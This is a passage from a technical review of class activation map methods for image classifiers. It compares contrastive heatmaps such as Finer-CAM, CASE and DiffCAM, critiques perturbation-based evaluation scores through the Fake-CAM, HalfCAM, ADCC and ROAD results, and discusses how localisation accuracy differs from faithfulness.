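Williamson and colleagues say that heatmaps for "airplane" and "barbell" should differ more than those for "terrier" and "poodle", but their test applies the same 50% limit to every pair. Sorting the pairs by class similarity would show how much of the agreement comes from related classes. Using pictures that contain two classes in separate places, such as grids of photographs, would avoid the problem because the evidence for each class would have its own location.

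DenseNet was the only network on which every method passed, which they attribute to its sparse, class-specific activations. In the layer they used, an average of fewer than 20 channels were active per class, compared with several hundred in the other networks.

They don't give the number of channels in that layer. In the standard DenseNet-201, each layer adds 32 channels to a growing stack, so even 17 active channels would be more than half. The count may therefore be low because the layer is narrow. The classifier also uses the whole stack, so a heatmap made from this one layer leaves out most of what determines the score.

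A second run supports this reading. Williamson and colleagues moved the target layer to the normalisation step just before the pooling, which includes the whole stack, and about 1,050 channels were active. Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, LayerCAM and Ablation-CAM all failed there, and only CASE and Score-CAM passed. Grad-CAM therefore failed on all four networks when DenseNet-201 was tested at the layer most comparable to those in the others. Retraining DenseNet-201 on CIFAR-100 from five different random starts didn't change the passes at the original layer. This rules out luck in training as the explanation, but the choice of layer could still account for the passes.

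### Subtraction and projection

Finer-CAM and CASE remove the shared evidence in different ways. Finer-CAM, which Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, designed for telling similar species and car models apart, subtracts the rival's channel weights:

αₖ = αₖᶜ − γ × αₖᵈ

where d is the rival class and γ sets the strength of the contrast. With γ = 0 this is plain Grad-CAM, and with γ = 1 it explains the full difference between the two scores. For "dog" against "cat", γ = 1 gives the weights 1.5, −1.5 and 0. The fur channel drops out because it favours both animals equally, and the heatmap is 12 on the dog and −6 on the cat, or 12 and 0 after the ReLU.

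The subtraction has to come before the ReLU. Subtracting one finished heatmap from the other would give 10 on the dog instead of 12, because the ReLU has already changed to 0 the −2 that showed the dog counting against "cat". Zhang and colleagues found that subtracting finished heatmaps gave noisy results.

CASE projects the target's gradient instead. It first uses the network's mistakes on a separate set of pictures to find the classes most often confused with the target, three of them in the main experiments, and averages their gradients. It then removes the part of the target's gradient that points in the same direction as this average:

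g′ = g − [(g · r) / (r · r)] × r

where g is the target's gradient, r is the rivals' average gradient and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. The heatmap uses g′ in place of g.

In the example, we can use the class weights as gradients, since the two differ only by a constant factor. The dot product of the "dog" and "cat" weights is −0.5 − 0.5 + 0.25 = −0.75, and that of the "cat" weights with themselves is 1.5. The fraction is therefore −0.5, and because CASE subtracts this negative multiple, it adds half of the "cat" weights to the "dog" weights. The resulting weights are 0.75, 0 and 0.75, which give a heatmap of 9 on the dog and 3 on the cat.

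The projection made the heatmap worse, since the plain dog map had 0 on the cat. The two lists of weights point partly in opposite directions because each face counts against the other animal. The projection removes that opposition, along with the negative cat-face weight that kept the cat out of the heatmap. If the two lists point in broadly the same direction, as they should for two similar birds, the fraction is positive and the projection does subtract.

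The altered network from earlier, with 3 added to both cat-face weights, is such a case. The table compares the two networks' heatmaps for "dog" before the ReLU is applied.

| Method | Original: dog's cell | Original: cat's cell | Altered: dog's cell | Altered: cat's cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 10 | 0 | 10 | 12 |
| Subtraction, γ = 1 | 12 | −6 | 12 | −6 |
| Subtraction, γ = 0.6 | 11.2 | −3.6 | 11.2 | 1.2 |
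| Projection | 9 | 3 | 11.2 | 1.4 |

Both contrastive methods correct the altered network's heatmap, which had its peak on the cat, but only full subtraction gives the same heatmap for both networks. Projection still depends on weights that have no effect on the probabilities, which is the problem contrast is meant to solve. Finer-CAM has the same problem at its default setting of γ = 0.6, which leaves 40% of any shared weights in place.

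### How well the contrast works in practice

Zhang and colleagues tested Finer-CAM on five datasets, each made up of similar-looking classes. In most experiments, they trained a linear classifier on top of CLIP's image encoder, a vision transformer. A transformer divides the picture into patches and mixes information among all of them, so each cell in its output is even less tied to its place in the picture than a cell in a convolutional network's output, and the results may not carry over to convolutional networks.

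They subtracted the three classes most similar to the target and averaged the results before the ReLU. To measure the effect, they introduced the *relative drop*:

relative drop = (fall in the target's probability) − (fall in the most similar class's probability)

after masking the top 5% of pixels. A high value means that the masked pixels mattered to the target but not to its closest rival. With only two classes it would always be twice the ordinary drop, because one probability rises by as much as the other falls.

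| Dataset | Relative drop: Grad-CAM | Relative drop: Finer-CAM | Deletion area: Grad-CAM | Deletion area: Finer-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds-525 | 0.174 | 0.192 | 0.079 | 0.076 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 0.101 | 0.112 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| Cars | 0.055 | 0.060 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| Aircraft | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| FishVista | 0.177 | 0.193 | 0.037 | 0.039 |

Finer-CAM raises the relative drop on every dataset, by 9% to 16%, but hardly changes the deletion area. Zhang and colleagues argue that deletion doesn't account for similar classes and that the whole curve is a poor test of small details. Their argument is reasonable, but the evidence for Finer-CAM then comes largely from the relative drop, a measure made for it.

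On Birds-525, the relative drop depended on which rival class was subtracted. Subtracting only the network's second choice gave 0.198, the highest of all, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this directly optimises the measure. Subtracting the third choice gave 0.178, and subtracting the fourth gave 0.174, the same as plain Grad-CAM. The heatmaps also changed with the rival. For one yellow bird, Grad-CAM marked the neck and chest, which the rival classes shared, while the three contrasts marked the wing, the head and the back.

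The share of the heatmap inside the annotated box is independent evidence because calculating it doesn't involve a rival class. This share rose from 58.2% to 62.9% on CUB-200, but only from 56.1% to 56.5% on cars and from 60.8% to 61.4% on aircraft. One explanation for the larger gain on birds is that similar birds often appear against similar backgrounds, which the subtraction removes.

Finer-CAM can't correct for a poor classifier. The linear classifier on CLIP correctly classified 95.3% of the pictures in Birds-525 but only 58.4% of those in CUB-200. In the failures that Zhang and colleagues show, Grad-CAM marked large areas outside the object, often because the prediction was wrong, and Finer-CAM did no better.

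Williamson and colleagues tested CASE for faithfulness by removing the highest-ranked pixels and measuring how much the probability of the predicted class fell.

| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet-201 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASE | 0.205 | 0.116 | 0.141 | 0.132 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.192 | 0.113 | 0.136 | 0.133 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.187 | 0.124 | 0.140 | 0.102 |
| LayerCAM | 0.169 | 0.125 | 0.141 | 0.154 |
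| Score-CAM | 0.206 | 0.125 | 0.135 | 0.147 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.170 | 0.114 | 0.134 | 0.135 |

Of the 20 comparisons between CASE and another method, 15 showed no significant difference. CASE was significantly better in three and significantly worse in two, both on VGG-19. (The paper's text also lists Grad-CAM++ as better than CASE on VGG-19, but its figures show the opposite.) CASE never differed significantly from Grad-CAM. CASE's heatmaps are more specific to the class but no more faithful on this test.

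Contrast helped less here than one might expect, given that a probability depends on differences between scores. Williamson and colleagues suggest that the features which set a class apart may affect its probability less than strong features it shares with other classes. This makes sense with 1,000 classes. Removing a bird's distinctive wing mainly raises the probabilities of similar birds, whereas removing the whole bird lowers the scores of all the birds and so raises the probabilities of hundreds of other classes.

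CASE also has an advantage in its own class-sensitivity test. The network often confuses the second most probable class with the first, and when it does, CASE removes the second class's direction from the first class's heatmap before the two heatmaps are compared. Using one, three, five or ten rival classes made little consistent difference to the results of either test.

### Comparing a picture with other pictures

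The methods so far contrast two classes through the classifier's weights. *DiffCAM* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) instead contrasts the picture with a group of reference pictures. If those show cats, the heatmap shows how the picture differs from typical pictures of cats.

Global average pooling gives one list of numbers, z, for the picture and one for each reference picture. The channel weights are

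w = V⁻¹ (z − μ)

where μ is the average list for the reference group and V is a matrix that describes how much the group varies. A small constant added to V's diagonal keeps the calculation stable. If the channels vary independently, each weight is simply the picture's difference from the group divided by that channel's variation. A channel counts for a lot if the picture is unusual in it and the reference pictures are all alike.

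In the four-cell example, the means are 2 for dog face, 1 for cat face and 2 for fur. Suppose the reference cats average 0, 2 and 2 for the same channels, and each channel has a variation of 1. The channel weights are then 2, −1 and 0, and the heatmap is 16 on the dog and −4 on the cat. This heatmap looks much like Finer-CAM's, but it is computed without the class weights.

That independence can make the heatmap misleading. Suppose a fourth channel detects grass, and the classifier gives it a weight of 0 for both classes. If the dog is on a lawn and all the reference cats are indoors, the channel's values for the dog picture differ greatly from those for the cats, which hardly vary, so *DiffCAM* gives the channel a very large weight. The heatmap would mark the lawn, although the lawn had no effect on either score. *DiffCAM* therefore shows how the network's features for one picture differ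 from those for others, which isn't always why the network chose its answer.

Li and colleagues argue for their approach using the example of a student who fails a language test. Writing counts more than reading toward the result, but this student writes as well as those who passed and reads much worse. An explanation based only on the classifier's weights would attribute the failure to writing, while a comparison with the students who passed would attribute it to reading. This is a fair objection to using the weights alone. But multiplying the weights by the student's differences from the passing group would also identify reading, and would still reflect how the classifier decides.

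On 500 ImageNet images with ResNet-50, *DiffCAM* had an IoU of 0.534, LayerCAM 0.535 and Grad-CAM 0.528. XGrad-CAM scored only 0.447, although it should match Grad-CAM here, so the set-up probably differed between methods. In a separate test of faithfulness on 1,000 images, Li and colleagues describe *DiffCAM* only as competitive with the other methods.

*DiffCAM* did better on chest X-rays, where a comparison with healthy patients is natural. The measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high if the brightest pixels lie inside the region that doctors marked and the heatmap covers most of that region. For pneumonia, *DiffCAM* scored 0.492 and Grad-CAM 0.467. For collapsed lungs, they scored 0.093 and 0.076, which is so low that neither heatmap would be much use for finding the condition.

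The reference group can also come from the picture's own class. Li and colleagues took handwritten zeros that a network had misread, mostly as sixes, and used ordinary zeros as the reference. The heatmaps marked breaks in the loop and stray strokes, which the researchers suspect caused the errors. Erasing the strokes and running the network again would test this. The method needs no class scores, so it also works on self-supervised networks, where Finer-CAM and CASE have nothing to subtract.

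Li and colleagues report that *DiffCAM* passes the sanity check of randomising the network's weights. However, the first stage of that check randomises the layer that produces the class scores, which DiffCAM, like the averaged map, doesn't use. Its heatmap therefore can't change at that stage if the reference pictures stay the same.

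## What perturbation scores reward

The evidence for most of the methods described so far includes scores for average drop, average increase, insertion or deletion. These perturbation scores measure how the network's output responds to changes in the picture. They need no human annotator, and researchers usually treat them as measures of faithfulness. Poppi and colleagues tested how far this interpretation holds by scoring a heatmap that explains nothing.

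### A mask that keeps almost everything

Fake-CAM is a heatmap with the value 1 at every pixel except the top-left one, where it is 0. Multiplying a picture by it blackens only that pixel. The heatmap is the same for every picture, network and class.

Poppi and colleagues scored Fake-CAM and several real methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures. These are the percentages for ResNet-50:

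| Method | Average drop (lower is better) | Average increase (higher) | Deletion (lower) | Insertion (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 0.38 | 47.54 | 38.06 | 38.72 |
| Grad-CAM | 32.99 | 24.27 | 17.49 | 48.48 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 12.82 | 40.63 | 14.10 | 53.51 |
| Score-CAM | 8.61 | 46.00 | 13.33 | 54.16 |

Fake-CAM has the best average drop and the best average increase. Its average drop is low because its mask blackens only one pixel, so the network receives nearly the same image twice. Average increase counts any rise in confidence, however small, and blackening one pixel probably raises confidence about as often as it lowers it. A mask that changes almost nothing therefore scores close to 50%.

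Poppi and colleagues write that Fake-CAM beats the real methods on both average drop and average increase for all six networks they tested. Their results support this for average drop, but Score-CAM had the higher average increase on ResNet-101 (47.93 compared with 43.98) and ResNeXt-101 (47.70 compared with 42.43). Average increase is still a poor measure, since an uninformative explanation scored close to the best real one.

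The same weakness may affect comparisons between real methods. On ResNet-50, the normalised Grad-CAM++ heatmap had a mean value of 44%, twice Grad-CAM's 22%, so it left much more of the picture visible. That alone may explain some of its advantage in average drop. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Score-CAM's heatmaps were slightly smaller than those of Grad-CAM++ and had a lower average drop.

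Fake-CAM is a constant mask, not an averaged activation map. The two are easy to confuse because the paper gives every cell of each of the N feature maps, except one corner cell, a weight of 1/N. Applied to the activations, those weights would produce an averaged map with a blank corner. But Poppi and colleagues describe the result as 1 almost everywhere and report a mean value of 100%. An averaged map follows the activations, so it changes with the picture, and in the four-cell example its mean after normalisation is only 42%. Fake-CAM's scores reveal a fault in two measures, but they are not evidence for or against averaging the feature maps.

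### Where insertion and deletion catch it

Insertion and deletion scores depend only on how the heatmap's pixels are ranked. All but one of Fake-CAM's pixels are tied, so the software removes or restores them in an arbitrary order. On ResNet-50, Fake-CAM does clearly worse than Grad-CAM on both scores, with a deletion area more than twice as large and an insertion area about ten points lower.

Deletion scores identify Fake-CAM as a poor explanation on all six networks, but insertion scores do not on VGG-16. Fake-CAM's insertion area there was 35.70, compared with 19.56 for Grad-CAM and 14.95 for XGrad-CAM, so an arbitrary order of pixels scored better than two real explanations. *Overview of Class Activation Maps for Visualization Explainability* (2023) overstates the findings when it credits Poppi and colleagues with showing that all four measures are easy to manipulate. Their experiment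 shows this for average drop and average increase, but its only evidence against insertion is the VGG-16 result.

Cai also points out that Fake-CAM makes average drop and average increase misleading, yet keeps average increase as one of three main measures. Another is average drop in deletion, which measures how much the network's confidence falls when its input contains only what the heatmap leaves out. A large drop counts as good. Fake-CAM leaves out only one corner pixel, so the input would be black apart from that pixel, and the network's confidence should collapse. The constant mask would therefore score very well on this measure too.

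### ADCC and the half-grey mask

Poppi and colleagues proposed a combined score, Average DCC or ADCC, that a constant mask of 1s can't win. It has three parts:

- *Average drop*, as before.
- *Coherency* compares the heatmap with a second one, which the same method draws for the picture after multiplying it by the first heatmap. It is the correlation between the two, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.
- *Complexity* is the mean value of the normalised heatmap, so it is low if the heatmap marks little of the picture.

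With all three written as fractions, the score is their harmonic mean:

ADCC = 3 / [1/coherency + 1/(1 − complexity) + 1/(1 − average drop)]

ADCC is a harmonic mean, so it is close to 0 if any of its parts is close to 0. Fake-CAM has perfect coherency and almost no drop, but its complexity is only 1/50,176 below 1. Its ADCC is therefore about 3/50,176, or 0.006%, which rounds to the 0.01% in the paper. On ResNet-50, the real methods scored between 75.27% (Grad-CAM) and 78.14% (Score-CAM).

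The remedy works against that mask but not against HalfCAM, a heatmap that is 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and one at 1. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) tested HalfCAM in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*. Across 1,000 ImageNet images and four networks, its average drop and ADCC were comparable to those of real methods.

HalfCAM's complexity is 0.5, and its coherency is 1 if its two odd pixels stay in place. If halving the brightness did not lower the network's confidence at all, ADCC would be 3 / (1 + 2 + 1) = 0.75, almost exactly Grad-CAM's score on ResNet-50. A mask at 30% brightness would score 0.82 even with an average drop of 20%, higher than any real method in that comparison. Networks are trained on photographs taken in all kinds of light, so they may well tolerate a good deal of dimming.

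Complexity also favours small heatmaps regardless of the object's size. If a dog fills the frame and the network uses all of it, a faithful heatmap has to be large, which lowers its ADCC. This term can determine which method ranks higher. On ResNeXt-50, Score-CAM had a far lower average drop than Grad-CAM (7.20% compared with 28.06%) and better insertion and deletion areas. Grad-CAM still had the higher ADCC, 76.09% compared with 75.38%, because its heatmaps were about half as large.

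### Pictures the network has never seen

All these scores depend on showing the network an altered picture, such as a dog with a flat grey hole in its head or a bright blob on a black background. These pictures look like nothing in the training data. If the probability of "dog" falls, the cause may be the missing head or the strangeness of the picture, and the two can't be separated from the score alone. A method whose masks create odd shapes or hard edges may therefore score better or worse just because its altered pictures look strange.

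One remedy is to replace the removed pixels with something less conspicuous. *Metric-Guided Synthesis for Class Activation Mapping* (Luque-Cerpa, Polgreen and colleagues, 2025) uses a heavily blurred copy of the picture in both its deletion and insertion tests, although a network can sometimes still recognise an object through the blur.

ROAD, short for Remove and Debias, fills each removed pixel with a mixture of its neighbours and a little noise. It also compares two altered pictures instead of comparing an altered picture with the original. For each fraction of pixels removed,

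difference = (probability after removing the least important pixels) − (probability after removing the most important pixels)

and ROAD is the mean of these differences, usually over 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the pixels. If strangeness lowers both probabilities by the same amount, it cancels out. A constant mask gains nothing either, because both of its orders are arbitrary. Domeniconi and colleagues found that ROAD gave low scores to HalfCAM, to random noise and to a mask of almost all 1s.

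Researchers can also retrain the network on altered pictures until such pictures are familiar to it. Retraining takes a lot of computation, and the scores then describe the retrained network rather than the original. It also lets the network learn from the shape of the holes, since a bird-shaped hole is a good clue that the picture showed a bird. *CAManim* (Kaczmarek, Miguel and colleagues, 2023) prefers ROAD partly because it prevents this kind of leak and takes less computation. ROAD makes the altered pictures less unfamiliar to the network but doesn't fully solve that problem, because a photograph with 80% of its pixels filled in from their neighbours is still not a natural photograph.

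The ROAD score depends only on how the pixels rank by heatmap value. When Domeniconi and colleagues raised every value of a Grad-CAM++ heatmap to the power 1/8, most of the heatmap turned bright, but the ROAD score stayed at 0.71. They therefore replaced average drop with ROAD in the ADCC formula. The resulting score, ARCC, fell from 0.83 to 0.63 for the same change.

To find out which scores to trust, Domeniconi and colleagues built a dataset in which they knew where the evidence was. Each picture shows one of six kinds of geometric shape on a crowded background from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The backgrounds come from the same pool for every class, so they can't help the networks, which still classified about 99% of the test pictures correctly. The researchers then produced heatmaps for these pictures with ten explanation methods and measured how well each score agreed with the heatmaps'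 similarity to the true shapes. ARCC agreed best and average drop worst. On a second artificial dataset, made of cartoon birds with removable parts, ARCC and ROAD did about equally well, and average drop again did worst.

This is good evidence against average drop, but weaker evidence for ARCC's advantage over ROAD. The first dataset deliberately includes very small shapes, which favours any score that penalises large heatmaps. A network might also recognise a triangle from one corner, and then the whole triangle would not be the true explanation.

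Another problem with ARCC's published formula is that ROAD can be negative, while a harmonic mean needs positive numbers. With a coherency of 1, a complexity of 0.5 and a ROAD score of −0.5, the formula gives 3, although the supposed maximum is 1. A program that computes ARCC needs an extra rule for negative ROAD scores.

### Can the scores tell whether a heatmap uses the class?

An averaged activation map or an Eigen-CAM heatmap is harder to dismiss as an explanation than a constant mask, because it marks something in the picture, even though it ignores the class. *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, the paper that introduced ADAPT-CAM, includes Eigen-CAM and Grad-CAM among its baselines and uses 500 pictures for each test. The flowers in the last two rows come from Oxford 102 Flowers, a collection of similar-looking species.

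| Network and pictures | Method | Insertion | Deletion | Average drop (%) | Average increase (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, ImageNet | Eigen-CAM | 0.526 | 0.092 | 48.97 | 3.10 |
| DenseNet-121, ImageNet | Grad-CAM | 0.517 | 0.097 | 52.79 | 10.80 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Eigen-CAM | 0.458 | 0.088 | 55.97 | 5.80 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Grad-CAM | 0.508 | 0.093 | 54.11 | 7.85 |
| ResNet-50, flowers | Eigen-CAM | 0.534 | 0.288 | 31.33 | 3.80 |
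| ResNet-50, flowers | Grad-CAM | 0.513 | 0.259 | 32.97 | 11.12 |

On DenseNet-121, Eigen-CAM scored slightly better than Grad-CAM on both insertion and deletion. The gaps were about the size of the standard errors, which were 0.012 to 0.014 for insertion and about 0.005 for deletion, so the two methods effectively tied. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had the better insertion area for ImageNet and the better deletion area for flowers, while Eigen-CAM was slightly better in the other two comparisons. A reader couldn't tell from the insertion and deletion scores alone which method uses the class.

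Eigen-CAM can score well because the test measures the probability of the class that the network predicted, which usually belongs to the most prominent object in the picture. That object also tends to produce the strongest activations, which Eigen-CAM marks. According to the paper, ImageNet pictures typically contain one dominant, often centred object. Removing that object lowers the probability of the predicted class, whether or not the heatmap method used that class. Eigen-CAM's good scores therefore show that it marked a region needed for the prediction, but they don't depend on the class.

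Average increase does separate the two methods on DenseNet-121 and on the flowers. The paper suggests that Eigen-CAM preserves confidence by keeping the whole dominant flower, but does not sharpen the evidence for one species. This is plausible because confidence can rise when a mask hides evidence for a rival class. But a low average increase is not a sign that a method ignores the class. XGrad-CAM, which does use the class, had average increases of only 3.60% on DenseNet-121 and 4.22% on the flowers, while Fake-CAM came close to 50% in the experiment of Poppi and colleagues.

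Some of the reported numbers also seem unreliable. Average increase is a count of pictures, but 3.10% of 500 is 15.5, so the number can't be a simple count from one run. XGrad-CAM and Grad-CAM should produce identical heatmaps at the last layer of ResNet-50, yet their deletion areas on ImageNet were 0.122 and 0.093, a larger gap than the one between Grad-CAM and Eigen-CAM.

The table uses the four-cell example to show what testing only one class would miss. It gives the test results for the averaged map and the two class maps, first for the predicted class "dog" and then for "cat", assuming that dimming part of the picture reduces that part's activations in proportion.

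| Target class | Heatmap | Probability, full picture | Picture multiplied by heatmap | Brightest cell deleted | ADCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Averaged map | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| Dog | Dog map | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Cat | Averaged map | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Cat | Cat map | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

For "dog", both heatmaps have an average drop of 0, both count as an increase, and the deletion test starts by removing the dog with either one. For "cat", deletion using the averaged map still removes the dog first, which raises the probability of "cat" from 0.18 to 0.82 when it should fall. Using the cat map lowers it to 0.05. The deletion test therefore distinguishes the two kinds of heatmap at its first step when the researcher runs it for "cat".

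ADCC is much less sensitive. The averaged map peaks on the wrong animal but still scores 0.70 for "cat", because two of ADCC's three components, coherency and complexity, don't depend on the class when the heatmap doesn't.

Researchers seldom score heatmaps for a class other than the one the network predicted. *JAFAR* (2025), which presents a way of enlarging coarse feature maps, also draws its Grad-CAM heatmaps for the predicted class and scores them with average drop, average increase and ADCC. *CAManim* comes closest to testing other classes, with a single photograph of a dog and a cat. With "dog" as the target, Eigen-CAM had a ROAD score of 0.124 at the last layer of DenseNet-169, slightly better than LayerCAM's 0.111. In another illustration with the same photograph and "cat" as the target, Eigen-CAM marked the dog and its ROAD score was negative. Kaczmarek and colleagues attribute this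 to Eigen-CAM's inability to distinguish between classes. They don't say which animal the network ranked first, and one photograph can't establish how large the effect usually is.

A brief literature search turned up no experiment that applies these scores to averaged activation maps for classes the network did not predict. A simple experiment would run deletion once for each class on photographs with two annotated objects in separate places. Photographs in which the second class has a probability above, say, 0.1 would work best, because a probability that starts near 0 has little room to fall.

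### Methods built to win

Once a field agrees on a score, people can design methods to raise it. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues do this openly with SyCAM, a program that searches for the channel-weight formula with the best value of a chosen score. It builds formulas by adding and multiplying Grad-CAM's mean gradients, the 5, 10, 20 or 50 largest of those gradients, Score-CAM's masked scores and Ablation-CAM's weights, sometimes with a ReLU. It tests them on larger and larger sets of pictures and drops a formula as soon as it scores worse than the best one so far.

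Each search ran for 24 hours on 3,925 pictures from ten ImageNet classes. The study's versions of deletion and insertion measure the change in the class score over ten steps, and a higher value is better for both.

| Network and score | Best existing method | SyCAM | Formula found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, deletion | Ablation-CAM, 0.3601 | 0.3619 | 5 × gradients + 50 largest + positive gradients + ablation weights |
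| VGG-16, deletion | Ablation-CAM, 0.1836 | 0.1883 | 2 × gradients + 5 largest + masked scores + ablation weights |
| VGG-19, deletion | Ablation-CAM, 0.1824 | 0.1825 | 10 largest gradients + ablation weights |
| ResNet-50, insertion | Grad-CAM, 0.2287 | 0.2296 | 50 largest gradients × masked scores |
| VGG-16, insertion | Score-CAM, 0.0320 | 0.0320 | masked scores (Score-CAM itself) |

The gains are tiny, and Luque-Cerpa and colleagues report them on the same images that the program used to choose the formula. With more than 1,000 candidates, part of the winner's lead is probably due to chance, and measuring how much would require new images. The best formula also changes with the network, the score and the number of steps. With 30 steps instead of ten, plain Grad-CAM won the insertion test on ResNet-50. If one formula captured what a network uses, it should win more consistently.

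The search is more useful for studying what the scores reward. When Luque-Cerpa and colleagues limited it to gradients and optimized for a low average drop on PASCAL VOC photographs, it produced a formula that sets every negative channel weight to 0. This cut the average drop from 30.38% to 20.49%. In the four-cell example, the average drop for "dog" is 0 with or without the negative weight, so the score doesn't reward keeping the evidence against a class.

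They also let the program optimise the share of the heatmap inside the infected areas that doctors had outlined on chest X-rays. The winning formula raised the gradients to the fifth power, which concentrates the heatmap on a few channels. Its share was 16.10%, compared with 15.67% for Grad-CAM. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues describe this as incorporating expert knowledge, but optimising for the doctors' outlines can pull the heatmap towards the infection even if the network relied on something else.

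*MetaCAM* (Kaczmarek, Miguel and colleagues, 2023) adds up the heatmaps of several methods and keeps only the highest-valued pixels. It decides how many to keep separately for each heatmap, by trying a range of thresholds on the image and taking the one with the best ROAD score. In one example its ROAD score was 0.393, while the 11 individual methods scored between −0.101 and 0.172. Part of that lead comes from how the threshold is selected, because the best of several thresholds can't score lower than any one of them. A fair test would choose the threshold with ROAD and judge the result with a different measure.

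## Where localisation and faithfulness part

A classifier that can tell a dog from every other class by its head hardly relies on the body. A faithful class map for that classifier is bright on the head and dim on the rest of the animal, while an annotator's box contains the whole dog. This partial-object problem is a defect when the map is used to find objects, but the map is correct as an explanation because the network hardly used the dim regions.

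The effect appears in the four-cell example if we remove the cat and let the dog fill both top cells, with its head on the left and its body on the right. The dog-face map then has an 8 on the head, and the fur map has a 4 in both top cells.

| Heatmap | Head | Body | IoU at threshold 0.25 | IoU at threshold 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog map | 10 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Averaged map | 4 | 1.33 | 1 | 1 |

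The body contributes a fifth as much to the score for "dog" as the head does, and the dog map makes it a fifth as bright. The averaged map makes the body a third as bright as the head, which exaggerates its contribution but lifts it over the threshold of 0.25, so the averaged map gets the better IoU. Real averaged maps don't always localise better. For example, LaFAM did worse than Grad-CAM on all six localisation measures for ImageNet-S.

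At a threshold of 0.1 both maps cover the dog perfectly, but only because the background in the example is 0. In *CREAM*, Xu, Hou and colleagues (2022) plotted CAM's values inside and outside the annotated object. Almost all the high values came from the most distinctive parts, such as a bird's head, while the bird's body and the background both had low values. The usual threshold of 20% cut off part of the bird, and one below 10% could include a lot of background.

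### Ducks and water

A class map can also extend beyond the object. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) prove in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* that even perfect knowledge of the class evidence may not be enough to outline an object. They treat a picture as a set of patches, each showing one cue, such as a duck's head, a duck's feet or water. They score each patch by the probability that a picture containing its cue is labelled "duck".

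A threshold can separate the duck from its background only if every cue on the duck has at least as high a probability as every cue off it. Suppose 60% of patches showing webbed feet come from pictures of ducks and the rest from pictures of geese, while 70% of patches showing water come from pictures of ducks. A threshold of 65% keeps the water and discards the feet. Lowering it to 55% keeps both, and raising it to 75% discards both.

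Choe and colleagues suggest adding pictures of ducks with their feet visible and pictures of water without ducks. This would improve the outline by changing what the classifier learns.

### Testing localisation methods on equal terms

Much of the work after CAM tried to make heatmaps cover more of the object. In weakly supervised object localisation, a network trains only on class labels and must then find the object. Published accuracy on this task had risen from 49.4% to 62.3% on bird photographs and from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet. Choe and colleagues doubted that the heatmaps had improved that much, because some researchers had chosen their settings using results on the test images, and because a fixed threshold suits some heatmaps better than others.

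They compared CAM with five later methods, all of which still draw the heatmap with CAM but train the network differently:

- Hide-and-Seek (HaS) hides random patches of the training pictures.
- ACoL has two branches and erases the region that one branch relies on most, so that the other has to learn from the rest.
- ADL also hides the strongest region during training, but needs no second branch.
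- SPG trains extra branches to separate object from background, using masks that the network produces itself.
- CutMix pastes patches from one training picture into another and mixes their labels.

A network trained in one of these ways may actually use more of the animal to classify the image. If so, its broader heatmap can be as faithful to that network as CAM's heatmap is to the network it explains.

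Choe and colleagues compared the methods on three networks and three image datasets: ImageNet, 200 bird species and 100 classes from OpenImages. For each combination, they tried 30 random settings and chose the best on a small annotated set, which was the same for every method and separate from the test images. The search took about 9,000 GPU hours.

The evaluation used only the heatmap for the correct class, so classification errors didn't count. For ImageNet and the bird images, the score is the share of boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5 at each method's best threshold. For OpenImages, which has exact outlines, the score is average precision, which combines the results at all thresholds. The table gives means over the three networks, in percent.

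| Method | ImageNet | Birds | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 63.5 | 68.8 | 59.1 |
| HaS, compared with CAM | −0.1 | +1.9 | −1.3 |
| ACoL, compared with CAM | −1.4 | −0.6 | −0.7 |
| SPG, compared with CAM | 0.0 | −2.8 | −0.5 |
| ADL, compared with CAM | −1.4 | +2.0 | −0.9 |
| CutMix, compared with CAM | +0.3 | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| Blob in the middle of the picture | 52.5 | 59.7 | 45.8 |
| Network trained on the annotated set | 66.3 | 92.0 | 68.7 |

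Across all nine combinations, CAM averaged 63.8%, and HaS, the best later method, averaged only 0.2 points more. HaS and ACoL spread the heatmap over more of the body, but this had little effect on the IoU when each method used its best threshold.

The last row comes from a network that learned to mark objects directly from the annotated pictures, which the other methods used only for choosing settings. It averaged 75.7%. To beat CAM, it needed one or two annotated pictures per class for the birds and OpenImages, and eight to ten for ImageNet. Someone who only wants to find objects will therefore probably gain more from annotating a few pictures than from a better heatmap.

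Birds were the hardest case for the heatmaps. With random settings, the methods did worse than the blob in the middle about 66% of the time. Choe and colleagues suspect this is because every picture in the collection contains a bird, so the network uses only the parts that help tell species apart, which excludes shared features such as feathers.

### What changed in later tests

The journal version, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020), averages box accuracy over IoU limits of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. It also scores each network at the end of training, because localisation fluctuates in the early stages and the best result during training may be luck. CAM now had the highest average, 64.5%, and the five later methods trailed by 0.5 to 3.7 points.

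The new results also separate classification from localisation. Networks trained with HaS and ACoL scored 2.8 and 2.3 points higher than the CAM networks on classification, but 1.4 and 3.7 points lower on localisation. Earlier papers had often counted a box as correct only if the class was also correct, so better classification could raise a network's localisation score.

Choe and colleagues also tested several gradient methods on OpenImages, blurring the heatmaps before scoring them. Plain pixel gradients scored 54.8% and guided backpropagation 54.2%, compared with 60.5% for CAM and 46.7% for the blob. Guided backpropagation failed the randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues but locates objects almost as well as plain gradients, so a localisation score would not have revealed the fault.

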